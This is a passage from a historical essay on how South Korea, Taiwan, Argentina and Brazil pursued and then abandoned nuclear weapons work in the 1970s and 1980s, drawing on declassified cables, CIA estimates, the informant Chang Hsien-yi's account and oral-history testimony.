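Hayes and Moon credit Park's retreat mostly to demonstrations of American commitment. In August 1975 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, visited Park, and the two agreed that their forces could stop a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border village of Panmunjom. The United States sent a fleet and flew daily practice bombing runs with B-52s, a bigger response than Park had expected. That show of force may have contributed to the suspension in December, but it came seven months after the cancellation in January, so it cannot explain that decision. Hayes and Moon also mention the joint American-Korean military command, but the two countries created it in 1978, so it can help explain only why Park did not start again.

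There is also good evidence for the threat. According to the CIA, an informal group of officials turned against the program in late 1975, and their decisive argument was that it endangered the alliance. Hayes and Moon describe American officials telling Park's senior staff the same thing directly in 1976. The explicit penalties in the November 1975 plan concerned reactors and loans, but the proposed talking points would have made the threat to the alliance clear to a Korean minister, since they said that independent plutonium production "could seriously affect our political and security relationships".

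The two retreats probably had different causes. Reactor loans, the Canadian deadline and French reluctance are enough to explain the January retreat, when South Korea risked losing much of its nuclear power program over a plant that France might never build. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose argument Choi and Lee discuss, sees such economic costs as central because South Korea depended on markets led by the United States. The alliance mattered more in December, when Park gave up a secret military project.

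The promise and the threat also depended on each other, because Park would not have feared losing a guarantee he thought worthless. Once Carter seemed ready to withdraw the troops regardless, Washington had less to threaten with, and Korean officials tried using talk of a bomb as leverage of their own. Choi and Lee believe that Park had been bargaining this way since 1975, when he told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. On their account, he was willing to stop in return for concessions and held out to get more.

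We cannot tell from the files how far Park was bargaining, because they record what Korean officials chose to tell foreigners and what foreign intelligence services believed. Burr warns that Korean records of Park's own decisions may not exist, and that nobody is sure what became of Park's papers after his assassination. Historians still disagree about Park's adviser O Won-chol. The CIA counted him among the program's opponents, but the scholar Sung Gul Hong describes him as one of the people who ran it and hid it from the Americans. On the American side, the record of Schlesinger's talk with Park was still partly secret when Burr wrote, and the State Department's *US Department of State Cable, ROK Reprocessing Plant* (1976), on the agreement with Canada, is heavily redacted. These gaps tend to make the diplomats look more influential, because the files contain their arguments but not any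 doubts Park may have had about the program.

### Did the lost time matter?

The first test of prevention depends on when South Korea would have had a bomb if no one had interfered. Estimates made at the time differed by several years.

| Source of the estimate | Date | First weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Park's reported order to scientists | by November 1974 | 1977 |
| Early American intelligence estimate | November 1974 | 1980, if Seoul violated safeguards |
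| CIA and other agencies | January 1975 | 1985 at the earliest |
| Habib and Lord, plant on schedule | November 1975 | early 1980s |
| Habib and Lord, five-year moratorium | November 1975 | mid-1980s |

The ten-year figure comes from the CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975), which the agency released, with deletions, only in October 2024. It differs from the estimate of 1980 largely because the two assume different sources of plutonium. The estimate of 1980 assumed that Park would break safeguards and use fuel from a supplied reactor. The January 1975 study examined a route that avoided inspectors, in which Korean engineers would copy the Canadian reactor, and concluded that such a copy was unlikely to run before mid-1987. It identified technology as the main constraint and money as a minor one, since a small program would cost about $200 million over a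 decade and the defense budget was already about $1 billion a year.

Park suspended the project in 1976, years before a bomb was possible on either schedule, so the delay had not yet made a difference, though it could have by the time Chun took over. If the French plant had arrived on time and the early estimates were right, Chun would have inherited a bomb, or a program very close to one, and might have demanded much more in return for giving it up. If the ten-year estimate was right, the work would have been unfinished in 1981 even without foreign obstruction. The slower schedule seems more likely, given what the CIA later learned about the warhead team.

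Obstruction seems to have worked mainly by making the program harder to pursue and less likely to succeed. Habib and Lord had reported that technical obstacles were already sobering Korean officials in the program, and predicted that losing the plant would discourage them from pursuing a bomb as a priority. They also warned that a direct confrontation could leave Park more committed. Ambassador Sneider wanted to avoid that too. In January 1976, he argued in the State Department's *Cable, American Embassy Seoul to the Secretary of State, 'ROK Nuclear Reprocessing'* (1976) that Washington could get its way without a "humiliating loss of face and prestige" for Park. Washington applied most of the pressure in private meetings, and Park never had to announce that he had given in.

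### Has it lasted?

South Korea has not resumed a weapons program, but in 2004 the government told the IAEA that its scientists had carried out nuclear experiments that should have been declared. In 1982, the year after Chun's closures, researchers separated a small amount of plutonium, which the agency put at about 0.7 grams. A bomb takes roughly ten thousand times as much. In 2000, others used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium to an average of 10 percent uranium-235, and in places to 77 percent. The CIA had noticed South Korean purchases of lasers 22 years earlier. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued. The experiments are weak evidence that South Korea revived its program, but better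 evidence that scientists keep their skills after a government decides to end one.

Several later events could have revived South Korea's motive for building a bomb. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991 but kept its troops there, and Seoul did not restart its program. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and has since built an arsenal. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly that South Korea might acquire its own weapons if the threat grew. Three months later Washington promised closer consultation on nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed the country's commitment to the NPT. This exchange resembled the one in Park's time. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research organization in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans favored a South Korean bomb.

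South Korean government policy in 2025 and 2026 has focused on nuclear fuel and submarines. A 2015 nuclear agreement already allowed enrichment up to 20 percent if the United States consented. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korea's plans for nuclear-powered attack submarines and said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. Fifty years earlier it had used a $249 million loan to stop a laboratory-sized reprocessing plant. Submarine fuel is harder to monitor because safeguards agreements let a state remove material for naval reactors from routine inspection.

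The foreign minister, Cho Hyun, denies any military nuclear purpose. In *Non-Proliferation as a Strategic Imperative*, published in April 2026 by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policymakers, he wrote that the submarines would carry conventional weapons and were not a step toward nuclear arms or a latent capability. Leaving the NPT, he said, "would mean becoming another North Korea". An enrichment plant would still add to South Korea's latent capability. When Burr reviewed South Korean estimates of the time needed for a first device in 2017, they ranged from six months to a year and a half. The shorter estimates would put the country close to what Levite and Dalton call the threshold.

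South Korea now builds and exports reactors, so no American loan gives Washington the leverage it had over Park. The country still buys its uranium and enrichment services abroad, and Hayes and Moon expected foreign suppliers to stop supplying it if it built a bomb. A domestic enrichment plant would weaken that restraint.

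## Intelligence and insider testimony: Taiwan

Taiwan promised the United States in 1976, 1977 and 1978 that it would stop nuclear work with military uses, but secretly resumed it in the 1980s. Since its leaders' assurances were unreliable, diplomatic cables are a poor guide to what its scientists were doing. Much of the better evidence comes from inspectors and from Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and CIA informant who was deputy director of the main nuclear institute.

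### Why Taiwan wanted a bomb within reach

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, badly shook Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, whose Nationalist government had lost the mainland to the communists in 1949. *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, an essay by the former State Department official Mike Weber in Thinking Taiwan, quotes American reports from the days after the test. Chiang told the Americans that Taiwan was China's "principal target" and that one attack could wipe it out. He also doubted that American nuclear forces would deter such an attack.

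By June 1966 the American embassy had a local source, a history professor with friends in the security bureaucracy, who named Chiang as the driving force behind a weapons project at the military's Chungshan institute. A vice minister of defense thought the project impractical, but Chiang insisted on it. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) reproduces the embassy's report. In 1967 the defense ministry proposed a $140 million program that included a reactor from the German company Siemens. Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, persuaded him that it cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with Washington. Chiang gave up that plan but kept the goal, and some officers later called Wu a traitor.

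Taiwan's confidence in American protection then fell. The United States had about 8,000 troops on the island before President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and fewer than 1,000 by 1977. It removed its nuclear weapons from Taiwan in 1974. Chiang's son and successor, Chiang Ching-kuo, wrote to President Ford in 1974 and 1975 asking him to reaffirm the American commitment, and Ford's second reply did not mention Taiwan's security. Nixon's opening to China thus gave Taiwan a stronger reason to want a bomb. It also gave Washington a stronger reason to prevent one, because a Taiwanese bomb would have damaged the new relationship with Beijing.

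### The reactor and the three-month goal

In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt NRX research reactor, the same model South Korea tried to buy. The Taiwan Research Reactor started up in April 1973 at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), officially a civilian laboratory. It used natural uranium fuel and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons while absorbing very few. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) summarizes an American intelligence estimate from November 1972 that put the reactor's plutonium output at enough for two weapons a year.

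The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, but the military controlled it and treated it as a secret. INER also built a small reprocessing facility, a plutonium chemistry laboratory and a factory that could make twice as much fuel as the reactor needed. It still lacked a large reprocessing plant. Washington refused to sell one in 1969. In February 1973 the West German foreign ministry, under American pressure, got a German firm to drop a similar deal. By October Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies.

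Taiwan was hedging. The 1972 estimate concluded that it intended to develop the ability to make and test a device, but probably would not go on to test or stockpile weapons, since that might provoke China and alienate the United States. The goal later became more specific. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, an Institute for Science and International Security book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, reports that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to reach the point where it could produce weapons within three to six months. The military believed that Taiwan could hold out against a Chinese attack for no longer than that. A bomb ordered after an attack began might be ready only as the island fell, so in practice the government would have had to order it during a crisis, before any fighting.

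To meet such a deadline, Taiwan had to do nearly everything in advance except separate the plutonium and assemble the weapon. It needed a supply of spent fuel, a reprocessing plant ready to operate, a laboratory to turn plutonium into metal, and a design its engineers trusted. The engineers could not test a bomb on such a small island, so they relied on computer simulations and experiments with conventional explosives. They planned to deliver a small weapon hidden in the spare fuel tank of a fighter jet. Lo and Chung's *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* reports Chang's recollection that the pilot would be unmarried and would not know what the plane was carrying.

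Robert Farley notes in The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* that a few months would presumably have been too short for either Beijing or Washington to stop the work. Until they began that work, officials could truthfully deny that they were building a bomb. They seem to have thought less about how they would use one. Albright and Stricker found no developed nuclear strategy, only an apparent belief that announcing a weapon would deter China.

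### The first halt, 1976 to 1978

In the summer of 1976 American embassies reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant, and the IAEA's head of safeguards found signs of possible secret reprocessing work at INER. Ambassador Leonard Unger delivered a formal protest in September. Taiwan answered that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo repeated the promise both to Unger and in public. Within four months the State Department learned that INER was still in touch with a Dutch supplier.

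American nuclear experts inspected INER in January 1977 and concluded that much of its research had more to do with explosives than with electricity. Soon afterwards someone, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American official about an opening in the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Operators could have used it to remove spent fuel unnoticed, though inspectors found no evidence that they had.

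The new Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan end all work on reprocessing, enrichment and heavy water production, shut down the reactor and send its plutonium to the United States. Taiwan accepted on 12 April, with one minor reservation, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. It canceled the Dutch deal, closed the laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium, ended a project to build its own heavy water reactor and shut down the research reactor. Only a few INER officials knew the real reason for the shutdown. The rest heard that it was routine maintenance.

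Taiwan soon asked to restart the reactor, and the State Department set out Washington's terms in *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977). Taiwan would ship the spent fuel to the United States at its own expense. Until it did, the IAEA would measure the fuel, watch workers move it into dry storage and seal each container. No more than about a quarter of a reactor load could stay in the cooling pond. The Americans also kept "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility on the island under the previous spring's agreement.

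They used that access in July 1978 and found research on separating isotopes with lasers, a possible route to enriched uranium. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), a cable that an American review panel declassified only in 2015, contains Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's letter to Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president. Vance wrote that another such case would force Washington to consider ending nuclear exports, on which Taiwan's power program depended. But he accepted that the laser work had not been a deliberate evasion. The accompanying talking points included a complaint that a laboratory designed to produce plutonium metal had not been converted to other work after 15 months.

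Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week, though, he replied that his government had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device".

American officials had several reasons to doubt Chiang. Taiwan had not kept his 1976 promise, and it was unclear whether he had deceived them or his scientists had continued on their own. The director of the Chungshan institute had opposed the 1978 inspection and did not support the government's policy against nuclear weapons work. Some research was also ambiguous, and one official told a colleague that "bomb-related work" might be continuing without a bomb as its purpose. In September 1978 State Department intelligence analysts found no evidence of a weapons program, but they still wanted to watch some of INER's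 projects closely.

Taiwan's reason for wanting a bomb was also growing stronger. The embassy had warned in 1977 that fear for the island's security would keep giving some officials an argument for nuclear weapons. In January 1979, just after Washington recognized Beijing, a senior Taiwanese official told a defense symposium that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons and should not suffer for keeping its promise too strictly. Others at the symposium opposed him. American inspectors found nothing suspicious that May.

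### The second attempt and the informant

Taiwan resumed weapons work in the 1980s. Albright and Stricker write that the 1977 agreement had stopped the work only temporarily, because Taiwanese officials could exploit ambiguities in the text. INER simulated nuclear explosions on computers under civilian cover stories, and Taiwan began building a secret plant to separate plutonium.

Chang had worked on the program almost from the beginning. He joined the Chungshan institute as an army captain in 1967, trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering. He returned in 1977 to lead the work on simulation codes. In *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, a CNN article based on an interview with Chang, Cheung reports that Chang agreed to talk to the CIA during an American trip in 1980, passed a lie-detector test and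 became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer called "Mark" in Taipei safehouses, answered questions about INER's projects and photographed documents.

By 1987 Chiang Ching-kuo was seriously ill, and Taiwan was moving from martial law toward elections. According to Albright and Stricker, the Reagan administration feared that General Hau would try to take power when Chiang died and then order the building of nuclear weapons. American officials also thought Chang's information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to trace to him. Chang sent his wife and three children to Japan on 8 January 1988 and flew out the next day on a passport the CIA had supplied. In Tokyo, a stranger handed his wife a letter that revealed he was a spy.

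Chiang died on 13 January, four days after Chang left. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, was a reformer without Chiang's long history with the program, and Washington pressed him at once. American officials who visited INER found a "hot cell" facility, shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control, that could be used to extract plutonium. Taiwan had not yet separated plutonium there, but building the facility broke its earlier commitments. Lee gave Reagan written assurances, and Taiwan agreed to dismantle the facility and shut the reactor permanently. Workers filled the unfinished reprocessing plant with concrete to make it unusable, which took 50 trucks and most of the island's concrete output for a day. Taiwan shipped its heavy water to the United States, and by late 1988 Washington no longer had serious concerns.

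The two governments had been cooperating on the reactor until the week Chang left. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), a list of declassified State Department files, includes one from 22 December 1987 about help converting the reactor to a safer fuel. Another, from 7 January 1988, is a draft agreement on the second phase of removing the reactor's spent fuel, which contained plutonium. Taiwan was building a plant to extract plutonium while it negotiated this removal.

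### How close was Taiwan?

Published estimates of how close Taiwan was to a bomb differ partly because they measure different things. The American estimate of 1972 was that Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. Wohlstetter's team put it within a year of a bomb in 1977. The BBC's 2017 article *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* says it was one or two years away in 1988 but gives no source for the figure. Cheung cites proliferation experts who considered the program near completion. General Hau's three to six months was a target, and there is no public proof that INER met it.

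A retired military chief said in 2000 that Taiwan had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction around the time of the shutdown. Every working reactor sustains one, so his statement is less informative than the fact that Taiwan had separated no plutonium in the new facility and had not finished the reprocessing plant. Taiwan had earlier obtained a small amount of plutonium from the United States for experiments, but much less than the kilograms a bomb needs. Taiwan could plausibly have built a bomb in one or two years if the government had ordered one and nobody had intervened, but no public evidence shows that Chiang or Hau gave that order.

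If the 1977 and 1988 estimates are even roughly right, Taiwan came no closer to a bomb in those eleven years. Without the first halt, it might have had the capability it wanted by about 1980. American pressure was much of the reason, although Taiwan's leaders may have slowed the work themselves to avoid a break with Washington.

### Chang's story and his critics

Most of what is publicly known about the second attempt depends on Chang and on Albright and Stricker, because the American government has released few of its files from the 1980s. Even some titles in the National Archives' list are secret. Albright and Stricker openly admire Chang and call him a patriot. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, gave their book two stars out of five and wrote that it left much to be desired.

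Other evidence supports the core of Chang's story. The New York Times named him as an informant in March 1988, and the reactor's closure is beyond dispute. Taipei newspapers reported that he had fled with secret blueprints, but Chang told the BBC that he took no documents because the Americans already had the evidence and needed him only to confirm it. This fits Albright and Stricker's claim that Washington had other sources in the 1970s, before Chang worked for the CIA. Some details vary. Chang dates the CIA's approach to 1982 in his oral history, while Cheung says he was talking to the agency in 1980. It is harder to confirm Chang's claim that Madame Chiang Kai-shek and generals loyal to her set up a separate chain of command to speed up the bomb.

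Chang's explanations of his motives deserve more caution. He told the BBC that the 1986 Chernobyl accident made him question the program, but by Cheung's dates he had already been an informant for two years. Chernobyl might explain why he continued or agreed to leave, but not why he began. He has also said that he feared a Chinese attack and ambitious politicians who might use the weapons, and that the most important reason he agreed to help was the CIA's promise to keep him safe. He may have had all these motives, but he described them about thirty years later, after being called a traitor for much of that time.

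Chang's Taiwanese critics mostly accept the facts but object to what he did. Wang Ting-yu, who chaired the parliament's foreign affairs and defense committee, told the BBC that betraying one's country was unforgivable whatever one's politics. Wang's party officially opposes nuclear weapons, so his objection does not depend on wanting a bomb. Alexander Huang, a strategic studies scholar at Tamkang University, calls Chang a traitor on the grounds that the weapons could have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing.

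Huang's argument assumes that Taiwan could have finished a bomb and kept it. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had warned that China would respond with force if Taiwan acquired one, and Albright thinks Washington might have cut military aid. Su Tzu-yun, of a defense research institute in Taipei, says precision missiles can now do much of what Taiwan wanted tactical nuclear weapons for. These are good reasons to doubt that a bomb would have made Taiwan safer, but the complaint remains that one colonel, working for a foreign intelligence service, had no right to make that choice for the country. However, Taiwan was not yet a democracy, and its public had no say in starting the program either.

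### Why detection mattered

The halt of the 1970s made Taiwan's second attempt easier to stop, though it did not end the program. The 1977 agreement banned both the production of material and work toward reprocessing and enrichment, so Washington could object to an unfinished plant without proving that Taiwan had decided to build a bomb. American experts already had a right to enter the facilities. In *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1997), Albright and Corey Gay argued that these constraints "proved essential" in the late 1980s.

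Inspections alone were not enough. According to Albright, American officials did not know how to get past Taiwan's cover stories, and Chang gave them evidence that Taipei could not deny. Inspectors could then see what he had described. The earlier confrontations had also depended on discoveries by embassies and the IAEA in 1976, American and international inspectors in 1977, and another American team in 1978. Each discovery allowed Washington to intervene again, and without them it would have had only Chiang's promises.

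A policy that depends on repeated detection can fail even when each violation is likely to be caught. If outsiders had an 80 percent chance of catching each of four violations, they would catch all four only about 41 percent of the time. The policy can still work after one miss, because a plant takes years to build and inspectors may find it later. But Taiwan was trying to get within months of a weapon, and once it got there, a single miss could have given it enough time to finish one.

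Taiwan was also unusually easy to watch. Its elite talked to foreigners, the CIA recruited people inside its nuclear establishment, and it depended on imported equipment. Burr contrasts Taiwan with China in the 1960s, when the Johnson administration decided that force was too risky and found that embargoes could not stop a determined adversary.

### An ending without a defense treaty

On 15 December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognize Beijing. The United States then withdrew its remaining forces from Taiwan and let the defense treaty lapse at the start of 1980. In 1982 it told China that it would gradually reduce arms sales to the island. If allies refrained from building bombs because of security guarantees, Taiwan should have become harder to stop.

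Taiwan tried again, and the Thinking Taiwan essay attributes the program's persistence largely to fear of abandonment. But in 1988 Taiwan gave up the program without regaining its defense treaty with the United States or settling its conflict with China. Losing the US guarantee therefore helps explain why Taiwan tried again, but not why it stopped.

Washington could still threaten to stop supplying enriched uranium for Taiwan's power reactors and arms, for which it remained Taiwan's main source. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 allowed the United States to keep supplying defensive weapons but did not promise that it would fight for the island. Albright and Stricker conclude that Taiwan had to choose between relying on the United States and facing China alone. Because Taiwan had no other protector, the threat to withdraw even this partial commitment was effective.

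The timing makes it hard to say whether the earlier delay decided the outcome. Because the work was unfinished when Lee took office in January 1988, he could cancel a program instead of deciding whether to surrender a working capability. Surrendering one would have been harder if Hau and other officers wanted to keep it. The case therefore meets the test that political change come before completion. But Chiang had accepted the American demands in 1977 and might have done so again if he had lived.

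Taiwan has not resumed the program, although the BBC reports that some later presidents hinted at reviving it and dropped the idea when Washington objected. The BBC also says Taiwan is widely considered able to make nuclear weapons quickly, but Albright and Stricker think it would take several years to rebuild the facilities and expertise. Their estimate fits the program's history better, since Taiwan has lost the reactor, nearly all of its spent fuel and many of the people who worked on it. China's military threat, the original reason for the program, has grown.

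## Oral history and bilateral records: Argentina and Brazil

Neither Argentina nor Brazil relied on the United States for its survival, so Washington had less to threaten them with than it had with South Korea or Taiwan. The two countries settled the nuclear question largely between themselves over about twelve years, and they kept much of the technology. Some of the best evidence comes from the negotiators. In March 2012, seven retired officials, three Argentines and four Brazilians, answered historians' questions for three days in Rio de Janeiro. The transcript appears in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler 2015).

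The organizers used a method called critical oral history. They gave the witnesses about 200 pages of documents from the period, some written by the witnesses themselves, and questioned them together so that the documents or a colleague could correct a faulty memory. According to the editors, the hardest problem was that the witnesses made the cooperation sound smoother than the cables show. Both foreign ministries have a reason to tell it that way, because they use the success to resist more intrusive international inspection. The witnesses were also a narrow group. Six of the seven were diplomats, and the other had handled international affairs for Argentina's nuclear commission. None came from Brazil's armed forces, which ran the project that most worried outsiders.

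### What each country built outside inspection

Argentina was ahead of Brazil in the early 1970s. Its German-built power reactor, Atucha I, ran on natural uranium. Officials had chosen that type because they thought enrichment was "beyond the reach of countries like ours", but they changed their minds in 1978. Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige*, dates the secret enrichment project to 14 June of that year, when senior staff at the nuclear commission proposed a remote laboratory to its president, Carlos Castro Madero. They built it at Pilcaniyeu, a hamlet about forty miles from Bariloche.

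The engineers chose gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride through porous membranes and the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster. The gas corrodes most materials, so making membranes that would last was the hardest part. In February 1981 a twenty-stage pilot plant enriched a one-gram sample. Argentina announced the achievement in November 1983. A Brazilian diplomat then studied the local electricity supply and concluded that it could not power enough compressors to enrich uranium on any significant scale.

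Brazil's secret effort became known as the parallel program because it ran alongside the official one, which the country was buying from West Germany. Dunlap writes that President João Figueiredo, a general, approved it in 1979, while Doyle gives 1978. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories and budgets and tried different methods of enrichment. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, attributes this arrangement to rivalry over scarce money rather than grand strategy. Much of the funding came from trading uranium concentrate to Iraq for oil. Brazil also bought small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China, and centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe.

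The navy's centrifuges worked best. Its engineers had to develop a special steel after rotors of ordinary and stainless steel failed, and the national steelworks took a lot of persuading to make it. Dunlap writes that Brazil achieved industrial-scale enrichment in March 1982, but this is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. By Dunlap's own account, the navy was testing a cascade of nine machines three years later, far too few for a production plant.

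### Did either government want a bomb?

Doyle reports no evidence that Argentina worked on a weapon itself. The closest thing is that, after Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, some officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help secure the islands. They were about to lose power and could not have acted on the idea.

Brazil showed more signs of interest in a bomb than Argentina did. In 1967 its nuclear commission ordered a study of whether the country could build one. In 1985 newspapers quoted the army minister as favoring the development of a bomb. José Goldemberg, a former science minister who had overseen the nuclear program, believed that the air force would have designed an explosive at its aerospace center near São Paulo. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo,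 in northern Brazil. Brazilian officials told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste, and the government denied until 1990 that they were a test site. That September President Fernando Collor sealed one of them and then renounced even "peaceful" nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations.

The shafts are good evidence that people in the air force wanted to set off a nuclear explosion, but weaker evidence that the government did, because each armed service ran its own projects. Spektor finds that the parallel program aimed at low enrichment and that any talk of highly enriched uranium was about the distant future. The navy, which won the struggle for money and control, argued against weapons and wanted a reactor for submarines. Mallea and colleagues describe the advocates of a bomb as few and isolated, and interpret much of what they said publicly as an attempt to weaken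 the civilian president who followed Figueiredo.

This reading is reasonable, but it rests on few documents and on witnesses who did not run the program. Officers who wanted a bomb would have had little reason to tell the foreign ministry. The evidence supports calling the parallel program a hedge for part of the armed forces and a source of nuclear latency for the country as a whole.

### What the supplier restrictions did

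The restrictions began before Jimmy Carter took office. After India's test in 1974, the United States withdrew its guarantee of fuel for Angra I, Brazil's first power reactor, which an American company was building. Brazil signed its large agreement with West Germany the following year. Carter attacked that deal during the 1976 election campaign, and Spektor writes that in 1977 he convinced West Germany to withhold the enrichment and reprocessing technology. Doyle is less favorable to Carter, writing that West Germany at first rejected American appeals and that the quarrel damaged relations between Washington and Brazil. Either way, the deal lost momentum. In August 1979 an Argentine diplomat reported that Brazil's official program was slowing and that many Brazilians doubted the Germans would ever deliver.

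Carter's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, signed in March 1978, required any country that received American nuclear fuel or technology to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities. Under the act, Washington soon suspended supplies of enriched uranium for Argentina's first nuclear export, a reactor it was building in Peru. In the 1980s American diplomats also persuaded suppliers not to sell key components for a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, and Argentina could not complete it. Doyle concludes that export controls slowed projects in both countries and raised their costs. The nuclear agencies then had to defend late and expensive plants against other claims on the budget, at a time of high inflation and heavy foreign debt. The delay caused by export controls is hard to measure because the lack of money would have held up the work anyway.

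The restrictions also started work that might not otherwise have begun. Argentina's engineers proposed Pilcaniyeu three months after Carter signed the law. Roberto Ornstein, the nuclear commission's representative at the Rio meeting, said the decision to develop gaseous diffusion "was a consequence of Carter's policy". Although former officials have an interest in blaming an American president for a secret plant, the timing supports Ornstein's account. So does Argentina's earlier decision to rule out enrichment and build a power program that did not need it. In Brazil, disappointment with the German deal helped the armed forces win approval for the parallel program.

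This left the United States worse off in one respect, because the German plants would have operated under IAEA safeguards, whereas Pilcaniyeu and the Brazilian navy's centrifuges did not. Obstruction slowed both programs but made them harder to see, and it left each country with engineers who could build the equipment themselves. Some participants in Doyle's workshop thought the controls had made Argentina and Brazil less likely to join the NPT.

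The pressure also brought the two countries closer. They had long agreed that the NPT was unfair, since it let five states keep nuclear weapons and restricted everyone else's technology. As long as both stayed out, Washington could not single out either one. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a Brazilian diplomat who had served in Buenos Aires in the early 1970s, recalled the two countries "sitting side by side on the defendants' bench". In August 1977 an American congressman, Paul Findley, traveled to both capitals and proposed that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants outside the NPT. The Brazilian foreign ministry rejected the plan immediately, but the Argentines liked it and spent much of the next decade trying to persuade Brazil to accept it.

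### From the dam to mutual inspection

Argentina and Brazil had to settle a dispute over water before they could reach a nuclear agreement. Since the mid-1960s, Brazil and Paraguay had been planning a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu on the Paraná River, less than ten miles upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina wanted to build its own dam a little further downstream, and the height of each dam affected the other. Four attempts to draft a nuclear agreement failed between 1967 and 1979. Brazil's President Figueiredo, who had lived in Argentina as a child while his father was in exile, took office in 1979 determined to resolve the water dispute, and that October the three countries agreed on river levels.

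In May 1980 Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935, and he and General Jorge Videla, the head of Argentina's military junta, concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement. It covered expert exchanges, joint research, uranium prospecting and fuel manufacture. It did not restrict enrichment or provide for inspections.

Before Argentina revealed Pilcaniyeu in 1983, its president informed Brazil in a personal letter, which soon leaked to *Folha*. The courtesy pleased Brazilian officials, but their nuclear agencies redoubled their own efforts to enrich uranium. Five months later, a Brazilian diplomat informally proposed that the two countries renounce nuclear explosions together. Argentina, by then under an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry found no support elsewhere in its government and had to withdraw the proposal.

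Brazil's generals handed over power in March 1985. President-elect Tancredo Neves died before taking office, and his deputy, José Sarney, replaced him. Documents in the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* show that the following months were tense. In September the Argentine ambassador asked to see Brazil's foreign minister about the army minister's remarks on the bomb. On 10 October a Brazilian military plane left its planned route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice.

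Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu in late November. Alfonsín asked to visit the Itaipu dam, still a symbol of the two countries' past dispute. He also proposed mutual inspections, but Sarney would agree only to a joint declaration of peaceful purposes and a working group.

The visits to secret plants began in July 1987, when Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu at Alfonsín's invitation. That September, Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could now enrich uranium too, before announcing it publicly. Alfonsín visited the navy's enrichment center at Aramar, in the town of Iperó, in April 1988, and Sarney saw the unfinished reprocessing plant at Ezeiza in November. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission had advised against opening Aramar because he feared that one visit would lead to demands for more, which it did. The working group became a permanent committee that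 met every 120 days, and technicians from each country began visiting the other's plants.

The next two presidents, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Collor in Brazil, went further than the existing arrangement, although they came from opposition parties and many observers had expected them to let it lapse. Both had won election on promises to control inflation, and both wanted foreign investment and technology that suspicion about their countries' nuclear programs put at risk. In November 1990 they agreed to a common system of accounting and inspection for all nuclear material. Their governments put this into a treaty at Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991, gave up nuclear explosions of every kind, and created an agency to carry out the inspections.

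### How the joint agency works

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro, began work in July 1992. Each country reports what nuclear material it has, where it is and how much moves in or out. ABACC then sends inspectors to check those reports against what is in the plants. Brazilians and Argentines inspect each other's sites, which Doyle's workshop summed up as "neighbors watching neighbors". The inspectors come from a country with similar plants, and their government would have the most to fear from a diversion. Many inspectors had trained in the United States, and Doyle's participants thought this was why inspections could begin so soon.

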